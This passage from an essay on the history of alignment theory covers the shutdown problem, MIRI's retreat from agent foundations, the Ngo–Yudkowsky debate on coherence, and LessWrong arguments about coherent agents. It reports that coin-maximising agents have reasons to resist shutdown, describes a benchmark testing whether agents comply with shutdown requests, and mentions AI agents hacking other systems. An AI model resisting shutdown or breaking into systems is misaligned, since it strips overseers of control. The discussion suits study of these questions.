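Both agents get the maximum Usefulness score because the metric compares each run only with other runs of the same length. But the neutral agent collects far fewer coins, and the gap grows without limit as the longer run offers more of them. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off not having paid whether or not he goes to jail, forgetting that paying affects whether he goes to jail. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that Usefulness differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

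Some of this drawback is unavoidable, since an agent that prolongs its operation whenever that brings in more coins has a reason to resist shutdown. Thorstad answers that a request can change what an agent prefers. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI might similarly prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop, because it respects the request or takes it as evidence of danger. Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care about interfering with the shutdown button as such, but Thorstad thinks an agent that respected human wishes would care.

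Experiments can test whether trained agents respect shutdown requests. *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), which lists Thornley among its contacts, inserts a shutdown request into recordings of AI agents at work. The agent can check that the request is valid, then halts or carries on. This measures compliance in realistic tasks, whatever kind of preferences the agent has.

### MIRI changes its priorities

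While Thornley was reopening the theory, MIRI was moving away from it. In November 2018 Soares had announced that the institute had begun new research that it would keep private by default, including a search for foundations for optimization that would be easier to understand and align than gradient descent. In December 2020 MIRI reported that this work had largely failed, meaning that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In January 2024 the institute put policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations researchers left that year. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* reports that the former team has continued its work despite strong skepticism from much of the AI safety community.

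MIRI's stated reasons for retreating from agent foundations were slow progress and lack of time, not doubts about coherence. A 2021 conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky suggests that Yudkowsky's views on coherence hadn't changed, although he said deep learning had greatly changed his views on how AI would develop. In 2008 he had concentrated on AIs that gained power by improving themselves, and he hadn't foreseen how far developers could get by "throwing 10,000 TPUs at something," meaning Google's specialized AI chips. He described his 2008 argument as correct but about the wrong subject.

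Ngo suggested that one such surprise should make Yudkowsky less sure of his other abstractions, including the idea that powerful AIs will plan toward outcomes. Yudkowsky agreed that another surprise was possible, but didn't think anyone could count on a helpful one. When Ngo asked what a human's utility function would be defined over, Yudkowsky recommended that he look at a few dozen agents whose choices supposedly violated expected utility and work out how to take money from each.

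Ngo then raised people's instinct not to kill, which they don't experience as a means to anything. Yudkowsky answered that people often fail to notice the planning structure in their own minds. He also considered the Apollo space program much deeper evidence for utility than any predictive success in economics. Apollo is evidence that people can coordinate complicated plans to reach a distant goal, but it is weaker evidence for completeness, since its engineers presumably had gaps in their preferences.

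MIRI's earlier plans may also help explain the retreat. Wei Dai recalled that around 2013 the institute planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI itself, with a small team. A group that expects to build the first advanced AI can choose a design that fits its theory. Once large companies were building AIs by training neural networks, a theory of how to build an agent from scratch was much less likely to be used, even if every coherence theorem was sound.

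### Did the focus on coherent agents set the field back?

In 2023 a LessWrong contributor argued that it had, though only somewhat and with low confidence. The contributor criticized "strong coherence," the assumption that an AI will have one fixed utility function and choose whatever maximizes it. Humans don't work that way. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, but people value play and friendship for their own sake, and how much these values influence them depends on the situation. If training shapes AIs similarly, the contributor wrote, decision theory and much of MIRI's other work will be useless for aligning them.

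The contributor added that agents with changeable values wouldn't want to turn themselves into maximizers and would refuse a pill that did this. One commenter replied that such agents might still build maximizers. Humans haven't become coherent, but they are building AIs with new designs, and someone could always put a capable mind inside a program that scores its plans and picks the best. Another commenter thought the contrast was too sharp, since perfect coherence takes too much computation for anyone, and what matters is how coherent a system is.

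Ngo reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the field. He had been fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety, and had criticized both the coherence argument and the idea of perfect rationality. Around 2024 he took up agent foundations himself. In August 2026 he began a retrospective series on LessWrong, *What just happened?*, in which he argues that the field went wrong by giving up on deep theory. He considers agent foundations the only part of alignment research that consistently aims at new scientific concepts. In the second post, he argues that more pragmatic researchers helped the three leading AI companies push toward AGI in the name of safety.

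Ngo puts much of the blame on Open Philanthropy. By his figures, it gave $30 million to OpenAI, almost $10 million to university groups and $3.75 million to MIRI in 2017. He says it was following prestige, and that Dewey's main excuse for giving MIRI so little was its lack of support among AI researchers. This is unfair to Dewey, who gave that lack of support some weight but mainly doubted that the theory would apply to real systems. The figures also weaken the claim that a fixation on coherent agents held back the whole field, since by 2017 its largest funder was spending most of its money elsewhere.

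Ngo argues for theory from the history of science. When a commenter wrote that intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those in physics, he answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin. He listed expected utility among the simple theories that turned out to be powerful. Like Soares's 2015 list, his leaves out the failures. Other readers disputed whether theory came before the technology. One noted that steam engines came a century before thermodynamics, and another replied that James Watt's improved engine had depended on Joseph Black's discovery of latent heat.

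Another commenter thought events had vindicated the approach of Christiano and Amodei, who had expected to align systems much like existing ones. Ngo agreed that they had correctly predicted that AI would come close to human level without any fundamental new insight into intelligence. But he denied that this showed their safety strategy was working, and pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents had hacked other systems.

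In *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, a participant accepted that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, but complained that many agent foundations researchers conclude from this that experiments on current AIs reveal almost nothing about future ones. The coherence argument can encourage that conclusion because it predicts that the visible quirks of today's systems will disappear as they improve.

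Some early researchers claim much less for their work than Ngo does. A former research associate at the institute, credited with the main result in its paper on cooperation between programs, commented on the retrospective that agent foundations has little connection to aligning the AIs that companies are now developing. He called it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, and left others to decide whether to fund it.
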